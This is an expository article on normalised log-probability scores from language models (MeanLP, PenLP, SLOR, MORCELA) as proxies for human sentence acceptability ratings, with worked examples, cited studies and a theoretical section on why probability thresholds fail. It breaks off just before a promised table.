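# Normalised log-probability as a proxy for human sentence acceptability ratings, and where it fails

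## Acceptability ratings and sentence probabilities

Normalised log-probability estimates how natural a sentence will sound to people, using the probability that a language model assigns to it. Researchers take the logarithm of that probability, adjust it for the length of the sentence and sometimes for how common its words are, and compare the result with ratings from native speakers. The scores and ratings often rank sentences similarly. Linguists use the score to find out what a model has learned about a language, and engineers use it to judge the fluency of machine-written text.

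### The human rating

An acceptability rating records how natural a native speaker finds a sentence. Linguists often avoid the word "acceptability" with raters. Lau, Clark and Lappin (2014), in *Measuring Gradience in Speakers’ Grammaticality Judgements*, asked people recruited online about naturalness instead, to avoid biasing raters without linguistic training. One version of their questionnaire offered four options (extremely unnatural, somewhat unnatural, somewhat natural, extremely natural), stored as the numbers 1 to 4. Jang, Ilinykh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Sentence Acceptability Judgments in Multimodal Contexts*, used nearly the same scale. The other common scale runs from 1 to 7. Sprouse, Schütze and Almeida (2013), in *A comparison of informal and formal acceptability judgments using a random sample*, labelled its ends "least acceptable" and "most acceptable".

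One person's rating is noisy, so researchers average over raters. The 2014 study used about ten per sentence on the four-point scale, and the study by Sprouse and colleagues used 104 for each type of sentence. To get sentences of varying quality, Lau, Clark and Lappin (2016), in *Grammaticality, Acceptability, and Probability*, used round-trip translation, in which a machine translates a sentence into another language and back. One sentence from the British National Corpus, a large collection of British English, ended "their firepower was deadly" and averaged 3.69 out of 4. Translating it through Spanish changed "deadly" to "mortal", and the mean fell to 3.00. The version translated through Norwegian lost a verb ("their firepower fatal") and averaged 2.40. The version through Chinese, which began "When the Indians to hunt", averaged 1.79, and the version through Japanese, which ended "firepower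 they were fatal", averaged 1.18.

Raters use the middle of the scale when they judge sentences. Lau and colleagues had people use a 100-point slider to rate the acceptability of sentences, how odd or even numbers were, and how fat or thin drawn bodies were. Hardly anyone placed a number in the middle, but people spread the sentences along the slider much as they spread the drawings. Graded ratings matter for the comparison with a model because the model's score is also graded.

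People also differ in how they use a scale. Suppose that on a 1–7 scale one rater gives three sentences 7, 4 and 1, and a more cautious rater gives them 5, 4 and 3. The two agree about the sentences and disagree only about how far to move the pen. Schütze and Sprouse, in *Judgment Data*, a methods chapter for linguists, recommend converting each rater's numbers to z-scores:

z = (rating − that rater's mean) / that rater's standard deviation

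Both raters have a mean of 4. Their standard deviations are 3 and 1, so both sets of ratings become 1, 0 and −1. *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?* (Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues, 2024) gives examples of the resulting averages, using ratings that Sprouse and colleagues collected. "It is silly for one to sing in the shower" scores 1.19, meaning 1.19 standard deviations above the mean for the set. "Tanya danced with as handsome a boy as her father" scores 0.00, and "It seems a cat to be in the tree" scores −1.11. The conversion erases the difference between a cautious rater and an extreme one, so anyone who wants to know whether a model uses the scale the way people do needs the raw ratings.

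Neither acceptability ratings nor sentence probabilities measure grammaticality, which is whether a sentence conforms to the rules of the language. Speakers have no conscious access to those rules, only to their reaction to the sentence. Schütze and Sprouse liken acceptability to brightness or loudness, which experimenters can learn about only by asking people what they perceive. A speaker's reaction to a sentence depends partly on its grammaticality, but also on how hard it is to process and how odd its meaning is.

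Grammaticality and acceptability can therefore differ. In *Acceptable Ungrammatical Sentences, Unacceptable Grammatical Sentences*, Leivada and Westergaard (2020) give the example "Dogs dogs dog dog dogs". "Dog" can be a verb meaning to follow, so the sentence means that dogs that other dogs follow themselves follow dogs. It has the same structure as "Cats dogs chase love fish" and breaks no rule of English, but people reject it. Conversely, people tend to accept "More people have been to Russia than I have", although the second half supplies no group of people to compare with the first. Ratings reflect grammar along with everything else that influences a rater, so a linguist who wants to study grammar alone still has to separate it out, even with a score that predicts ratings well.

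According to Schütze and Sprouse, experimenters generally want raters to disregard the rules of school grammar, the truth or plausibility of the sentence, and the likelihood that anyone would say it. That likelihood is close to what a language model computes, which is awkward for using the model's probabilities as a proxy for the ratings.

### The model's log-probability

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the tokens that came before, and these probabilities add up to 1. The chain rule of probability turns the separate predictions into a probability for the whole sentence, by multiplication:

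P(t₁ t₂ … tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

Here P(t₂ | t₁) is the probability of the second token given the first. The products quickly become tiny, so researchers use logarithms, which turn the multiplication into a sum. The log-probability of a sentence is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. It is negative, and the closer it is to zero, the more probable the sentence.

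Take three short sentences, each with four tokens (the full stop counts as one). All the probabilities here are invented.

| Sentence | Token probabilities, in order | Product | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cat sleeps. | 0.1, 0.02, 0.05, 0.4 | 0.00004 | −10.13 |
| The cat sleep. | 0.1, 0.02, 0.002, 0.2 | 0.0000008 | −14.04 |
| The yak sleeps. | 0.1, 0.0001, 0.05, 0.4 | 0.0000002 | −15.42 |

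The first sentence's log-probability, in natural logarithms, is −2.30 − 3.91 − 3.00 − 0.92 = −10.13. The agreement error in the second sentence lowers its score by 3.91 points, as one would hope, with 3.22 of the drop at the token "sleep" and the rest at the full stop. But the third sentence has no errors and scores worst, purely because "yak" is a rare word. Lau and colleagues use the same two animals to point out that people find "I saw a cat" and "I saw a yak" about equally acceptable.

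Sentence length distorts the score in a similar way. Every token has a probability of at most 1, so its logarithm is zero or negative, and adding a token never raises the sum. The simplest correction is to divide by the number of tokens, which gives −10.13 / 4 = −2.53 for the first sentence. Researchers call this average MeanLP, and there are several more elaborate corrections for length and word frequency.

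Summing the log-probabilities of a sentence's tokens requires deciding how to treat the first token, which has nothing before it to condition on. Some models start every text with a special marker, and the first token's probability is then conditioned on that marker. Tjuatja and colleagues scored the OPT models this way. They also used the Pythia models, which were trained without such a marker, so for these they left the first token out of both the sum and the token count.

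Lau and colleagues explain why a sentence's raw probability can't be read as its degree of grammaticality, with 1 for perfect and 0 for hopeless. A sentence's probability is the chance that a sentence picked at random will be exactly that one, and the probabilities of all possible sentences sum to 1. The firepower sentence occurs once in a corpus of nearly five million sentences, and a new corpus of that size would almost certainly not contain it. Its probability is therefore far below one in five million, although its rating is close to the top of the scale. Linguists disagree on whether any probability threshold could separate good sentences from bad ones.

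### Correlation and the human ceiling

To compare log-probabilities with ratings, researchers nearly always compute a correlation over a set of sentences. With x for the model's score on a sentence, y for its mean human rating, and bars for averages over all the sentences, the Pearson correlation is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √( Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)² )

The Pearson correlation equals 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, 0 when there is no linear trend, and −1 when they lie exactly on a falling line. The Spearman correlation, written ρ, is the same calculation on ranks. The sentence with the highest score gets rank 1, the second highest gets rank 2, and so on, and the ratings are ranked the same way. ρ equals 1 whenever the two orders agree, however unevenly the scores are spaced.

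Lau and colleagues preferred Pearson in their 2014 study because it also reflects the size of the differences. They used it to check whether the choice of scale matters, and found correlations of 0.92 to 0.94 between the mean ratings from a yes/no question, the four options and a 100-point slider. Jang and colleagues report Spearman and add that Pearson gave very similar results.

Neither coefficient measures whether two sets of numbers have the same average or spread. Here are the five human means from the firepower sentence again, next to the ratings of two imaginary models.

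| Version | Human mean | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.69 | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| Via Spanish | 3.00 | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| Via Norwegian | 2.40 | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| Via Chinese | 1.79 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| Via Japanese | 1.18 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Pearson with human | | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Spearman with human | | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Model A rates every sentence near the middle of the scale, but its Pearson and Spearman correlations with human ratings are both perfect, because adding a constant to every score or multiplying them all by a positive number changes neither. *Machine individuality* (2026), which compares models' ratings of single words with published human ones, used a pleasantness scale from −3 to 3 for the models and from 0 to 1 for people, and the mismatch had no effect on the coefficient. Model B rates every sentence near the top or bottom of the scale, and still has a perfect Spearman correlation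 and a high Pearson correlation. Jang and colleagues found a similar pattern in the ratings that OpenAI's GPT-4o gave when asked, which had a correlation of 0.89 with human ratings but bunched at the two ends of the scale.

The problem is a little deeper for log-probabilities because a MeanLP of −2.53 is not on a 1–4 scale. Its level cannot be compared with human ratings until someone converts it. A linear conversion needs some human ratings to set the slope and intercept, and it cannot change the shape of the distribution, so scores that were bunched together stay bunched together.

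People do not predict each other's ratings perfectly, so a correlation of 1 is an unrealistic target. Researchers instead estimate a human ceiling, meaning how well some people's ratings predict other people's. *Quantifying sentence acceptability measures* compares several ways of collecting judgments and reports high reliability between participants, with numbered scales among the most stable methods. But the ceiling depends a good deal on how it is computed. Lau and colleagues drew one rating at random for each sentence and correlated it with the mean of the remaining raters, which gave 0.667 for the sentences based on the British National Corpus. When they instead used actual individuals who had rated at least a fifth of the set, they got 0.710, with much more variation from person to person. Tjuatja and colleagues, working with linguists' example sentences, split the ratings of each sentence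 into two random groups, correlated the two averages, and got 0.860.

The sentences differed, but part of the gap must come from the method, since an average over many raters contains less noise than one person's answer. A model with a correlation of 0.75 would exceed the first ceiling but fall below the last. A model that exceeds the single-rater ceiling predicts the average rating better than a typical individual does, which is a lower standard than "human performance" might suggest.

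### Why researchers want the proxy

The score needs no grammatical annotation or acceptability ratings. Lau and colleagues trained their models on raw text, and point out that moving to another language therefore takes only a corpus in that language. They also had a theoretical motive, arguing that if a model trained only on ordinary text can predict acceptability, a strict division into grammatical and ungrammatical sentences is no longer necessary to explain how people judge them.

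The score also doesn't require the model to follow instructions. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) imagine a model whose training text never contained the word "grammatical". It could learn as much about sentence structure as any other model but would be unable to answer the question "Is this sentence grammatical?" Something similar may happen in practice. When Jang and colleagues asked llava-1.5, an open-source model that takes both images and text, to rate sentences without any context, its ratings had a correlation of only 0.39 with human ratings, compared with 0.74 for the same model's MeanLP on the same sentences. Jang and colleagues suggest that the ratings may be poor because the model is weak at following instructions.

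Results like that encourage researchers to treat the score as evidence of what the model has learned, which a prompted rating (the number a model writes when asked to rate a sentence) may obscure. Jang and colleagues describe MeanLP as a proxy for the model's internal representation of acceptability. This is an interpretation, and the yak example shows that the score also reflects word frequency. Jang and colleagues also could not extract log-probabilities for their sentences from closed models such as GPT-4o, so they had to prompt those models instead.

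Linguists mainly use the score to test models, typically by checking whether a model gives the more acceptable of two nearly identical sentences the higher probability. Psycholinguists use it in experiments on people. *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference* (2025), a study of sentences like the one about Russia, used a frequency-corrected log-probability from two language models to control for the ordinary influences on acceptability before testing its own explanation. Machine translation systems have long used a length-adjusted log-probability to search for the best output, as Lappin (2026) notes in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*.

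Whether normalised log-probability can replace human acceptability ratings depends on the use. A linguist comparing two constructions needs it only to rank them correctly, but an engineer who wants to discard every sentence that people would rate below 2 also needs it to predict the ratings themselves. A correlation between log-probability and ratings is evidence only about the ranking.

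## From sentence probability to acceptability score

A linking function is a formula that turns a sentence's probability into a score to compare with human ratings. The common ones use some or all of the sentence's log-probability p, its unigram log-probability u (the log-probability it would have if its tokens occurred independently, each at its overall frequency) and its length ℓ in tokens. They differ in how strongly they correct for length and word frequency, and in whether researchers set the size of each correction in advance or fit it to human ratings.

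### Why the raw log-probability misleads

Length and rare words both lower a sentence's probability, but people largely discount both when they rate acceptability. Lau and colleagues note that joining two acceptable sentences with a conjunction often gives a perfectly acceptable sentence, but its probability may be only slightly higher than the product of the two sentences' probabilities. A short, rather bad sentence can therefore have a higher probability than a long, good one.

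Rare words have the same effect when sentence length is fixed, as with "I saw a cat" and "I saw a yak". The table below shows invented values that a model might assign to these sentences. The middle columns give each token's log-probability given the preceding words and its log-probability based on frequency alone.

| Token | After the preceding words | From frequency alone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
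| I | −3 | −4 | 1 |
| saw | −5 | −9 | 4 |
| a | −2 | −5 | 3 |
| cat | −8 | −10 | 2 |
| yak | −16 | −17 | 1 |

The columns sum to p = −18 and u = −28 for the cat sentence, and p = −26 and u = −35 for the yak sentence. These are natural logarithms, so the difference of 8 in p makes the cat sentence about 3,000 times more probable than the yak sentence. Every linking function is meant to remove that difference, or the difference that length creates, while keeping the difference between a good sentence and a bad one.

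### Correcting for length: MeanLP and PenLP

MeanLP, the average log-probability per token, is the simplest correction:

MeanLP = p / ℓ

MeanLP is a sentence's log-probability divided by its length. Using it as an acceptability score assumes that equally acceptable sentences have the same MeanLP whatever their length. A grammaticality cut-off on MeanLP can admit infinitely many sentences, but one on raw probability cannot, because the probabilities of all sentences sum to 1. For example, fewer than 100 sentences can have a probability above 0.01.

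MeanLP does not correct for rare words. The cat sentence gets −18 / 4 = −4.5 and the yak sentence gets −26 / 4 = −6.5, so the yak sentence still scores much lower.

PenLP divides by a dampened function of length:

PenLP = p / ((5 + ℓ) / 6)^0.8

Lau, Armendariz and colleagues (2020), in *How Furiously Can Colourless Green Ideas Sleep?*, took this formula from machine translation, where it offsets the advantage of short candidates. Lappin, who worked on that study, calls it a heuristic, and the 5 and the 0.8 do not come from a theory of acceptability. The divisor is 1 for a sentence of one token, 3.13 for twenty tokens and 5.01 for forty, so it grows by a factor of only 1.6 when the length doubles from twenty to forty. If a twenty-token sentence and a forty-token sentence both average −3 per token, MeanLP is −3 for both, but PenLP is −19.2 for the shorter sentence and −23.9 for the longer one.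 Using PenLP therefore means accepting that a longer sentence should score lower than a shorter one with the same average.

PenLP also ignores word frequency, so it gives the cat sentence −13.0 and the yak sentence −18.8. It was still the best of the functions for BERT and XLNet, which can use the words on both sides of a gap. For earlier models, the most successful function had been SLOR, which does correct for frequency.

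### Correcting for word frequency: SLOR

The syntactic log-odds ratio subtracts the unigram log-probability before dividing by length:

SLOR = (p − u) / ℓ

Pauls and Klein (2012), in *Large-Scale Syntactic Language Modeling with Treelets*, introduced the syntactic log-odds ratio (SLOR) for a different task, and Lau and colleagues adopted it for acceptability. Kann, Rothe and Filippova (2018), in *Sentence-Level Fluency Evaluation*, explain why SLOR subtracts the unigram log-probability by comparing "He is a citizen of France" with "He is a citizen of Tuvalu". The two sentences are equally fluent, but "Tuvalu" is rarer in most text. The subtraction is meant to keep a word's overall rarity from lowering the score, while still penalising a word that is rare in that particular position.

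The cat sentence has a SLOR of (−18 + 28) / 4 = 2.5, and the yak sentence has one of (−26 + 35) / 4 = 2.25. The gap per token shrinks from 2 to 0.25. A gap remains because the words "I saw a" help the imaginary model predict "yak" less than they help it predict "cat".

Hu and colleagues showed that SLOR equals a standard quantity from information theory. The pointwise mutual information (PMI) between a token t and the words c that precede it is

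PMI(t; c) = log [ P(t, c) / (P(t) × P(c)) ] = log P(t | c) − log P(t)

The pointwise mutual information (PMI) between a token t and the words before it, c, compares how often the two occur together with how often they would if they were independent. Adding log P(t | c) over all the tokens of a sentence gives p, and adding log P(t) gives u, so (p − u) / ℓ is the average PMI between each token and the words before it. The last column of the table lists the PMI values, which average (1 + 4 + 3 + 2) / 4 = 2.5 for the cat sentence.

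A token's PMI is positive when the preceding words make it more likely than usual, zero when they make no difference, and negative when they make it less likely. SLOR can therefore detect many grammatical errors, such as "The cat sleep", where "sleep" is less expected than "sleeps". But SLOR also rises with predictability that has little to do with grammar. In a stock phrase, each word strongly predicts the next, so the phrase should score well even if people find a fresher wording just as natural.

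Lau and colleagues also tried the difference p − u without dividing by length. Hu and colleagues interpret that difference as a comparison of two explanations of where a sentence came from, either that the language model produced it or that someone drew its tokens at random according to their frequency. The difference is the logarithm of how many times more probable the sentence is under the first explanation. It is 10 for the cat sentence, a factor of about 22,000. Each well-predicted token adds to the total, so longer sentences score higher merely because of their length, and dividing by ℓ removes that advantage.

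Another option is the ratio −p / u, which needs no division by length because both sums grow as the sentence gets longer. It gives −0.64 for the cat sentence and −0.74 for the yak sentence. Lau and colleagues found it about as good as SLOR.

They also applied this ratio to individual words, reasoning that a single syntactic error often produces one word with an abnormally low probability. Some of these scores use the ratio of a single word, from the lowest to the fifth lowest. Others average over the lowest quarter or half of the words, or over all of them. In the example, "cat" (−0.80) and "yak" (−0.94) have the lowest ratios. Most word-level scores performed about as well as SLOR, which suggests that a few words carry most of the information about what is wrong with a sentence.

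Two sentences that contain the same tokens in a different order have the same u and ℓ, so every sentence-level function above ranks them by p alone. The choice of function matters when researchers compare sentences with different words or lengths, as they must when they correlate scores with ratings over a whole collection.

### Fitting the corrections to ratings: MORCELA

SLOR applies the same corrections to every model: it subtracts all of u and divides by all of ℓ. Tjuatja and colleagues tested whether that suits every model, using a linking function with two adjustable numbers:

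MORCELA = (p − βu + γ) / ℓ

Here β sets the strength of the frequency correction and γ adjusts the length correction. The formula turns into SLOR when β = 1 and γ = 0, and into MeanLP when both are 0. It can also be written as SLOR plus two adjustments:

MORCELA = SLOR + (1 − β)(u / ℓ) + γ / ℓ

Because u is negative, a β below 1 restores part of the penalty on rare words that SLOR removed. A positive γ raises the scores of short sentences most. With γ = 12, a four-token sentence gains 3 points and a twenty-token sentence gains 0.6.

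To find β and γ for a model, Tjuatja and colleagues fitted a linear regression to human ratings:

rating ≈ a(p / ℓ) + b(u / ℓ) + c(1 / ℓ) + d

Dividing the first three coefficients by a gives β = −b / a and γ = c / a. The values of a and d only scale and shift the score, which does not affect a correlation.

Sprouse and colleagues had collected the ratings for example sentences from the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*. Tjuatja and colleagues kept only pairs of acceptable and unacceptable sentences that were equally plausible in meaning, which left 1,450 sentences with complete data. They scored these with Pythia models of 14 million to 12 billion parameters and OPT models of 125 million to 30 billion, each trained on about 300 billion tokens. To avoid testing a formula on the ratings used to fit it, they used five-fold cross-validation. They fitted β and γ on four fifths of the sentences, measured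 the correlation on the remaining fifth, and averaged the results over the five test sets.

MORCELA correlated better with the ratings than SLOR did for every model. The gains were largest for the two biggest Pythia models, up to 0.33 over raw log-probability and 0.17 over SLOR. MORCELA reached a correlation of 0.664 for the largest Pythia model, so SLOR must have reached about 0.49 and raw log-probability about 0.33. The human ceiling for these sentences was 0.860, so MORCELA closed 46 per cent of the gap between SLOR and the ceiling and fell about 0.2 short of it.

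| Model | β | γ | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 14 million parameters | 0.892 | 8.2 | 0.375 |
| Pythia, 160 million | 0.830 | 9.8 | 0.569 |
| Pythia, 1 billion | 0.699 | 11.6 | 0.645 |
| Pythia, 12 billion | 0.645 | 11.6 | 0.664 |
| OPT, 125 million | 0.743 | 13.4 | 0.606 |
| OPT, 30 billion | 0.611 | 14.2 | 0.653 |

β was below 1 in every model, so SLOR subtracts too much for rare words. γ was always positive, so SLOR also over-corrects for length and favours long sentences. PenLP's dampened divisor shifts scores in the same direction as a positive γ.

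The cat and yak sentences show how SLOR can over-correct for rare words. Suppose a better model learns that a yak is a fairly ordinary thing to see, and gives "yak" a log-probability of −13 after "I saw a", where the first model gave −16. The yak sentence now has p = −23, while u is still −35, so its SLOR rises to 3.0, above the cat sentence's 2.5. MORCELA, with the values fitted for the largest Pythia model, gives 2.92 for the cat sentence and 2.80 for the yak sentence. With the first model's p = −26, the same values give the yak sentence 2.05, which leaves a much larger gap between the two sentences than SLOR did. The best β therefore depends on how well the model predicts rare words.

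Tjuatja and colleagues proposed that larger models need less frequency correction because they make better use of context to predict rare words. The name of a chemical compound is rare in general but not in a chemistry article, so a model that uses the article well needs less correction. They tested the idea by running the Pythia models over about 100 million tokens of held-out text and measuring how steeply predicted log-probability fell as tokens became rarer. The slope was generally shallower for the larger models, and models with shallower slopes had lower values of β and higher correlations with human ratings.

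Earlier studies found the opposite pattern for reading times. Larger models predict how long people spend on each word less well than smaller ones do, and the mismatch is worst for rare words. Tjuatja and colleagues suggest that word frequency affects how fast people read more than how they rate the finished sentence. If so, a large model could predict rare words too well to match reading times and still be well suited to predicting ratings.

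MORCELA's gain over SLOR came more from its length correction than from its frequency correction. For the largest Pythia model, the sum of squared errors in predicting the ratings was 677.6 with SLOR, 670.0 after fitting only the frequency parameter β, 544.9 after fitting only the length parameter γ, and 498.8 after fitting both. For every model except the smallest Pythia, fitting both was better by two statistical criteria that penalise extra parameters.

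Tjuatja and colleagues explain the trend in β but not why γ should be positive. One possibility is that the first tokens of a sentence are hard to predict because they have little context, and a short sentence has few later tokens to offset their low probabilities. Another is that people slightly prefer short sentences. A regression on human ratings cannot distinguish these explanations, so γ may include a human preference as well as a correction for a fault in the model.

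That uncertainty is one drawback of fitting the score to ratings. Another is that MORCELA needs ratings for each model, and probably for each language, so its results are weaker evidence that a model can learn acceptability from text alone. But the regression has only four coefficients and three inputs (p, u and ℓ), so it cannot learn grammar from the ratings. Anything it predicts beyond the effects of frequency and length must come from the model's own probability. The older functions also depend partly on ratings, since Lau and colleagues compared thirteen of them and identified the best by their correlation with ratings.

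The fitted values may not carry over to other text. Cross-validation tests them on new sentences, but those sentences come from the same source, and the longest has 34 tokens. Daultani (2024), in *Examining Impact of Evaluation Dataset Characteristics on Acceptability Judgments*, found that sentences in common acceptability test sets are often shorter than those in ordinary writing. A value of γ that works for linguists' examples could therefore be wrong for newspaper prose. Tjuatja and colleagues expect the values to change with larger and more varied data.

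### Choices in computing the score

Researchers have to settle several details before they can compute any of these scores, and the details can change the result.

SLOR compares p with u, so both must cover the same tokens. When Tjuatja and colleagues dropped the first token for the Pythia models, they therefore dropped it from u as well. Dropping "I" from the cat sentence changes its MeanLP from −4.5 to −5.0 and its SLOR from 2.5 to 3.0, so scores are comparable only if they all follow the same convention. For XLNet, Lau and colleagues (2020) had to put a long dummy text in front of each sentence to get sensible probabilities.

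The formal definition of a text's probability used in *Revisiting the Estimation of Unigram Surprisal in Computational Psycholinguistics* (Hopton, Re and colleagues, 2026) also includes the probability that the text stops after its last token. Without that term, the product of the token probabilities is the probability that a text begins with those tokens, so the score does not penalise a fragment such as "The cat that I" for breaking off.

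BERT is trained to predict missing words from the words on both sides, so it has no natural left-to-right probability. Lau and colleagues hid each token in turn, took the probability BERT gave it based on all the others, and multiplied the results. These products are not true probabilities because they do not sum to 1 over all sentences, and rescaling them is impractical because there are infinitely many possible sentences. The study used them as a measure of the model's confidence. The derivation of SLOR as an average PMI between each token and the words before it does not apply to these products.

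**Words or pieces of words.** Most current models split rare words into several tokens, which affects the length correction. Suppose a model splits "yak" into two tokens with log-probabilities −15 and −1. The word still contributes −16 in total, but the sentence now has five tokens instead of four, so its MeanLP improves from −6.5 to −5.2. Splitting a rare word can therefore reduce how much it lowers the sentence's score.

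The effect on real data may be small. Kann and colleagues compared a model that predicted whole words with one that predicted word pieces, using 2,955 outputs from four programs that shorten sentences, each with human fluency ratings from 1 to 3. SLOR's correlation with the ratings was 0.454 for whole words and 0.437 for pieces, and the difference was not significant. The word-piece model had a vocabulary of 16,000 instead of 128,000 and trained in about 12 hours instead of five days. SLOR's correlation was higher than MeanLP's by about 0.05 for whole words but only 0.02 for pieces. They suggest that frequency differences may matter less among pieces.

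They also tried perplexity, a common measure of how well a model predicts a text, which is e raised to −MeanLP. Perplexity ranks sentences in exactly the reverse order of MeanLP, so a Spearman correlation would have been equally strong for both. But the strength of the Pearson correlation fell from 0.403 to 0.325 for whole words, because the exponential stretches the differences among the sentences with the lowest MeanLP.

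SLOR and MORCELA require the frequency of every token, ideally in the text that trained the model. The training text of the Pythia models is public, so Tjuatja and colleagues could count the tokens. When the training text is unavailable, researchers estimate frequencies from substitutes. In 2020 Lau and colleagues used an open reconstruction of the web text that GPT-2 was trained on, and crawled a bookselling site to rebuild a collection of novels that BERT was trained on. For GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B, Hu and colleagues used a million items from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages.

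Tjuatja and colleagues estimated token frequencies for OPT differently. They had the largest OPT model generate a large number of texts, on the assumption that its output resembles its training data. At each position they recorded the probability that the model assigned to every token in its vocabulary, and then averaged over the texts. This gives an estimate even for rare tokens that the model never generated, which simple counting would miss.

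Hopton and colleagues argue that this should be the general rule, and that both terms of the subtraction should come from the same model. Their example is "The soup was seasoned with", followed by "salt" or "coriander". With contextual probabilities from mGPT, a multilingual model, and frequencies from a standard word list, the PMI was nearly the same for the two words, 11.66 for "salt" and 11.52 for "coriander". With frequencies estimated from mGPT itself, the values were 16.67 and 22.94. An equal increase for every word would have added a constant to SLOR and left correlations unchanged, but "salt" rose by about 5 and "coriander" by more than 11, which could change how the two sentences rank.

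Estimating word frequencies from generated text has its own problems. Hopton and colleagues found that mGPT's output was skewed towards Hebrew, Greek and Russian, which makes it a poor guide to English frequencies, and they had to adapt their sampling to compensate. Counting words in ten million generated strings still missed some of the words they needed in each of their eleven languages, including more than half of the Finnish ones. Recording probabilities instead of counts reduced the variance of the estimates by a factor of 10 to 13. Noise in a frequency estimate lowers its logarithm on average, so the word looks rarer than it is and SLOR gives it too much credit. Hopton and colleagues tested their method on reading times and left acceptability judgments to future work, so its effect on the scores in this section is unknown. They also note that training a model to follow instructions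 moves its probabilities away from the frequencies in ordinary text, which makes any collection of ordinary text a poorer substitute for the model's own output.

**Unknown words and names.** Older models had a fixed list of words and replaced everything else with a single placeholder. In *Improving Automatic Evaluation of Acceptability Based on Language Models*, Daultani and Okazaki extend the France and Tuvalu example to "He is a citizen of Kiribati", and suppose that the model has never seen "Kiribati". They argue that the placeholder has a tiny unigram probability, so subtracting its logarithm inflates the sentence's SLOR and makes it look more acceptable than the other two. This depends on the placeholder being rare, which is doubtful in their set-up, because they replaced every word that occurred fewer than four times in the training text, and their test sentences based on the British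 National Corpus contain nearly one placeholder each. Whether or not the placeholder is rare, the score doesn't depend on which word it replaced.

To fix this, they replaced names, dates and similar expressions with labels. "Apple is set to hold its first event of the year on Tuesday" becomes "ORG is set to hold its ORDINAL event of DATE on DATE". They trained simple models that predict each word from the previous one, two or three words, once on ordinary text and once on text with labels. On sentences based on English Wikipedia, the correlation between SLOR and human ratings rose from 0.24 to 0.34 for the model that used three preceding words. On a small set of linguists' examples, it fell from 0.36 to 0.34. Wikipedia sentences contain about two such expressions each and the linguists' examples fewer than one, so the labels could help less with the linguists' examples.

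Models that use word pieces rarely need a placeholder because they can spell out any name. But a name such as "Kiribati" may take several tokens, and its length and frequency depend on where the model splits it.

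## What theory says a probability can reveal

Linguists have argued since the 1950s about whether sentence probabilities can reveal anything about grammar. In *Syntactic Structures* (1957), Noam Chomsky imagined ranking word sequences of a given length by how closely they approximate English statistically. He expected to find "both grammatical and ungrammatical sequences scattered throughout the list". His best-known example is "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which speakers recognise as grammatical although hardly anyone would have had reason to say it. Its reversal, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless", is ungrammatical.

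*Towards a Statistical Model of Grammaticality* (Clark, Giorgolo and Lappin, 2013) points out that Chomsky's example depends on the simple models of the time. A model that only counts word sequences cannot distinguish the two strings, because neither sequence appears in its training text. In 2000, Fernando Pereira showed that a model that groups words into classes, trained on newspaper text, gives Chomsky's sentence a significantly higher probability than its reversal. But these two strings contain the same words, and Chomsky's claim also covers strings with different words.

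### Why a fixed threshold fails

A cut-off on raw probability, unlike one on MeanLP, admits only finitely many sentences. Lau and colleagues put the maximum at 1/τ for a cut-off of τ. But a speaker can always add another clause to an English sentence, so any cut-off on raw probability excludes infinitely many grammatical sentences.

Language models give every string a probability above zero, including the ungrammatical "The cat sleep". Because probabilities sum to one, only finitely many strings can be at least as probable as this one, so infinitely many grammatical sentences must be less probable.

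This proof relies on sentences of unlimited length, so a threshold might still work for ordinary sentences or for normalised scores. Clark and colleagues tested both possibilities with a model that predicted each word from the previous two. They trained it on 600,000 sentences from the British National Corpus and tested it on 60,000 others, along with two damaged versions of each, one with the word order reversed and one with two words swapped that were three positions apart. The raw log-probabilities of the three sets overlapped completely.

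Normalised scores did better. Clark and colleagues placed a cut-off some distance below the average score of the undamaged sentences. The best cut-offs classified 98.9 per cent of sentences correctly when the damaged sentences were reversed, but only 77.3 per cent when they had words swapped. Some of the errors were harmless, since a swap can leave a sentence unchanged or merely odd ("It should be a match of a humdinger"). The test was easier than Chomsky's because both sets contained the same words and sentence lengths.

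### Messages and errors

Hu and colleagues explain the overlap with a simple model of how people produce text. A speaker chooses a message m with probability P(m) and then puts it into words, usually following the grammar but sometimes making an error. The probability of a string s adds up all the ways it could have come about:

P(s) = Σₘ P(m) × [ P(correct | m) × P(s | m, correct) + P(error | m) × P(s | m, error) ]

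A string is grammatical if it is the correct wording of some message, and ungrammatical if it can only result from an error.

Their example combines "the" or "a", "moon" or "moons", and "emerge" or "emerges" into eight strings. Three are grammatical: "The moon emerges", "A moon emerges" and "The moons emerge". "A moon emerge" is one change away from "A moon emerges" and two from each of the other grammatical strings, so its most likely message is that a moon emerges.

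The three messages are not equally probable. People talk about the moon more often than about a moon, and rarely about several moons. Hu and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, which gave the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge". Similarly, a model could reasonably give "He went to the store herself" a higher probability than "Cordelia went to the store herself", because sentences about an unnamed man are much more common than sentences about someone called Cordelia.

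To work out how much an error lowers a sentence's probability, suppose that an error has a small probability ε and that K different errors are possible at each step. One particular error then has a probability of about ε/K, and two particular errors together have a probability of about (ε/K)².

A grammatical string can arise directly from its own message, with probability (1 − ε)P(m). It can also arise from another message by way of an error, but that adds very little. Because ε is small, 1 − ε is close to 1, and so

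log P(s) ≈ log P(m)

An ungrammatical string s′ one error away cannot arise directly. Nearly all its probability comes from messages whose correct wording is a single error away, which gives

log P(s′) ≈ log P(m) + log ε + log A

Here A is the total probability of all those messages, divided by K × P(m). If m is the only such message, A is 1/K. Subtracting the second formula from the first gives

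log P(s) − log P(s′) ≈ −log ε − log A

The message cancels out. An error therefore lowers the log-probability by a roughly constant amount, whether the sentence is about dogs or quetzals.

### Why pairs separate and pooled sentences do not

Suppose ε is 0.01 and K is 20, so one particular error has a probability of 0.0005 and lowers the log-probability by 7.6 points. The other values in the table below are also invented.

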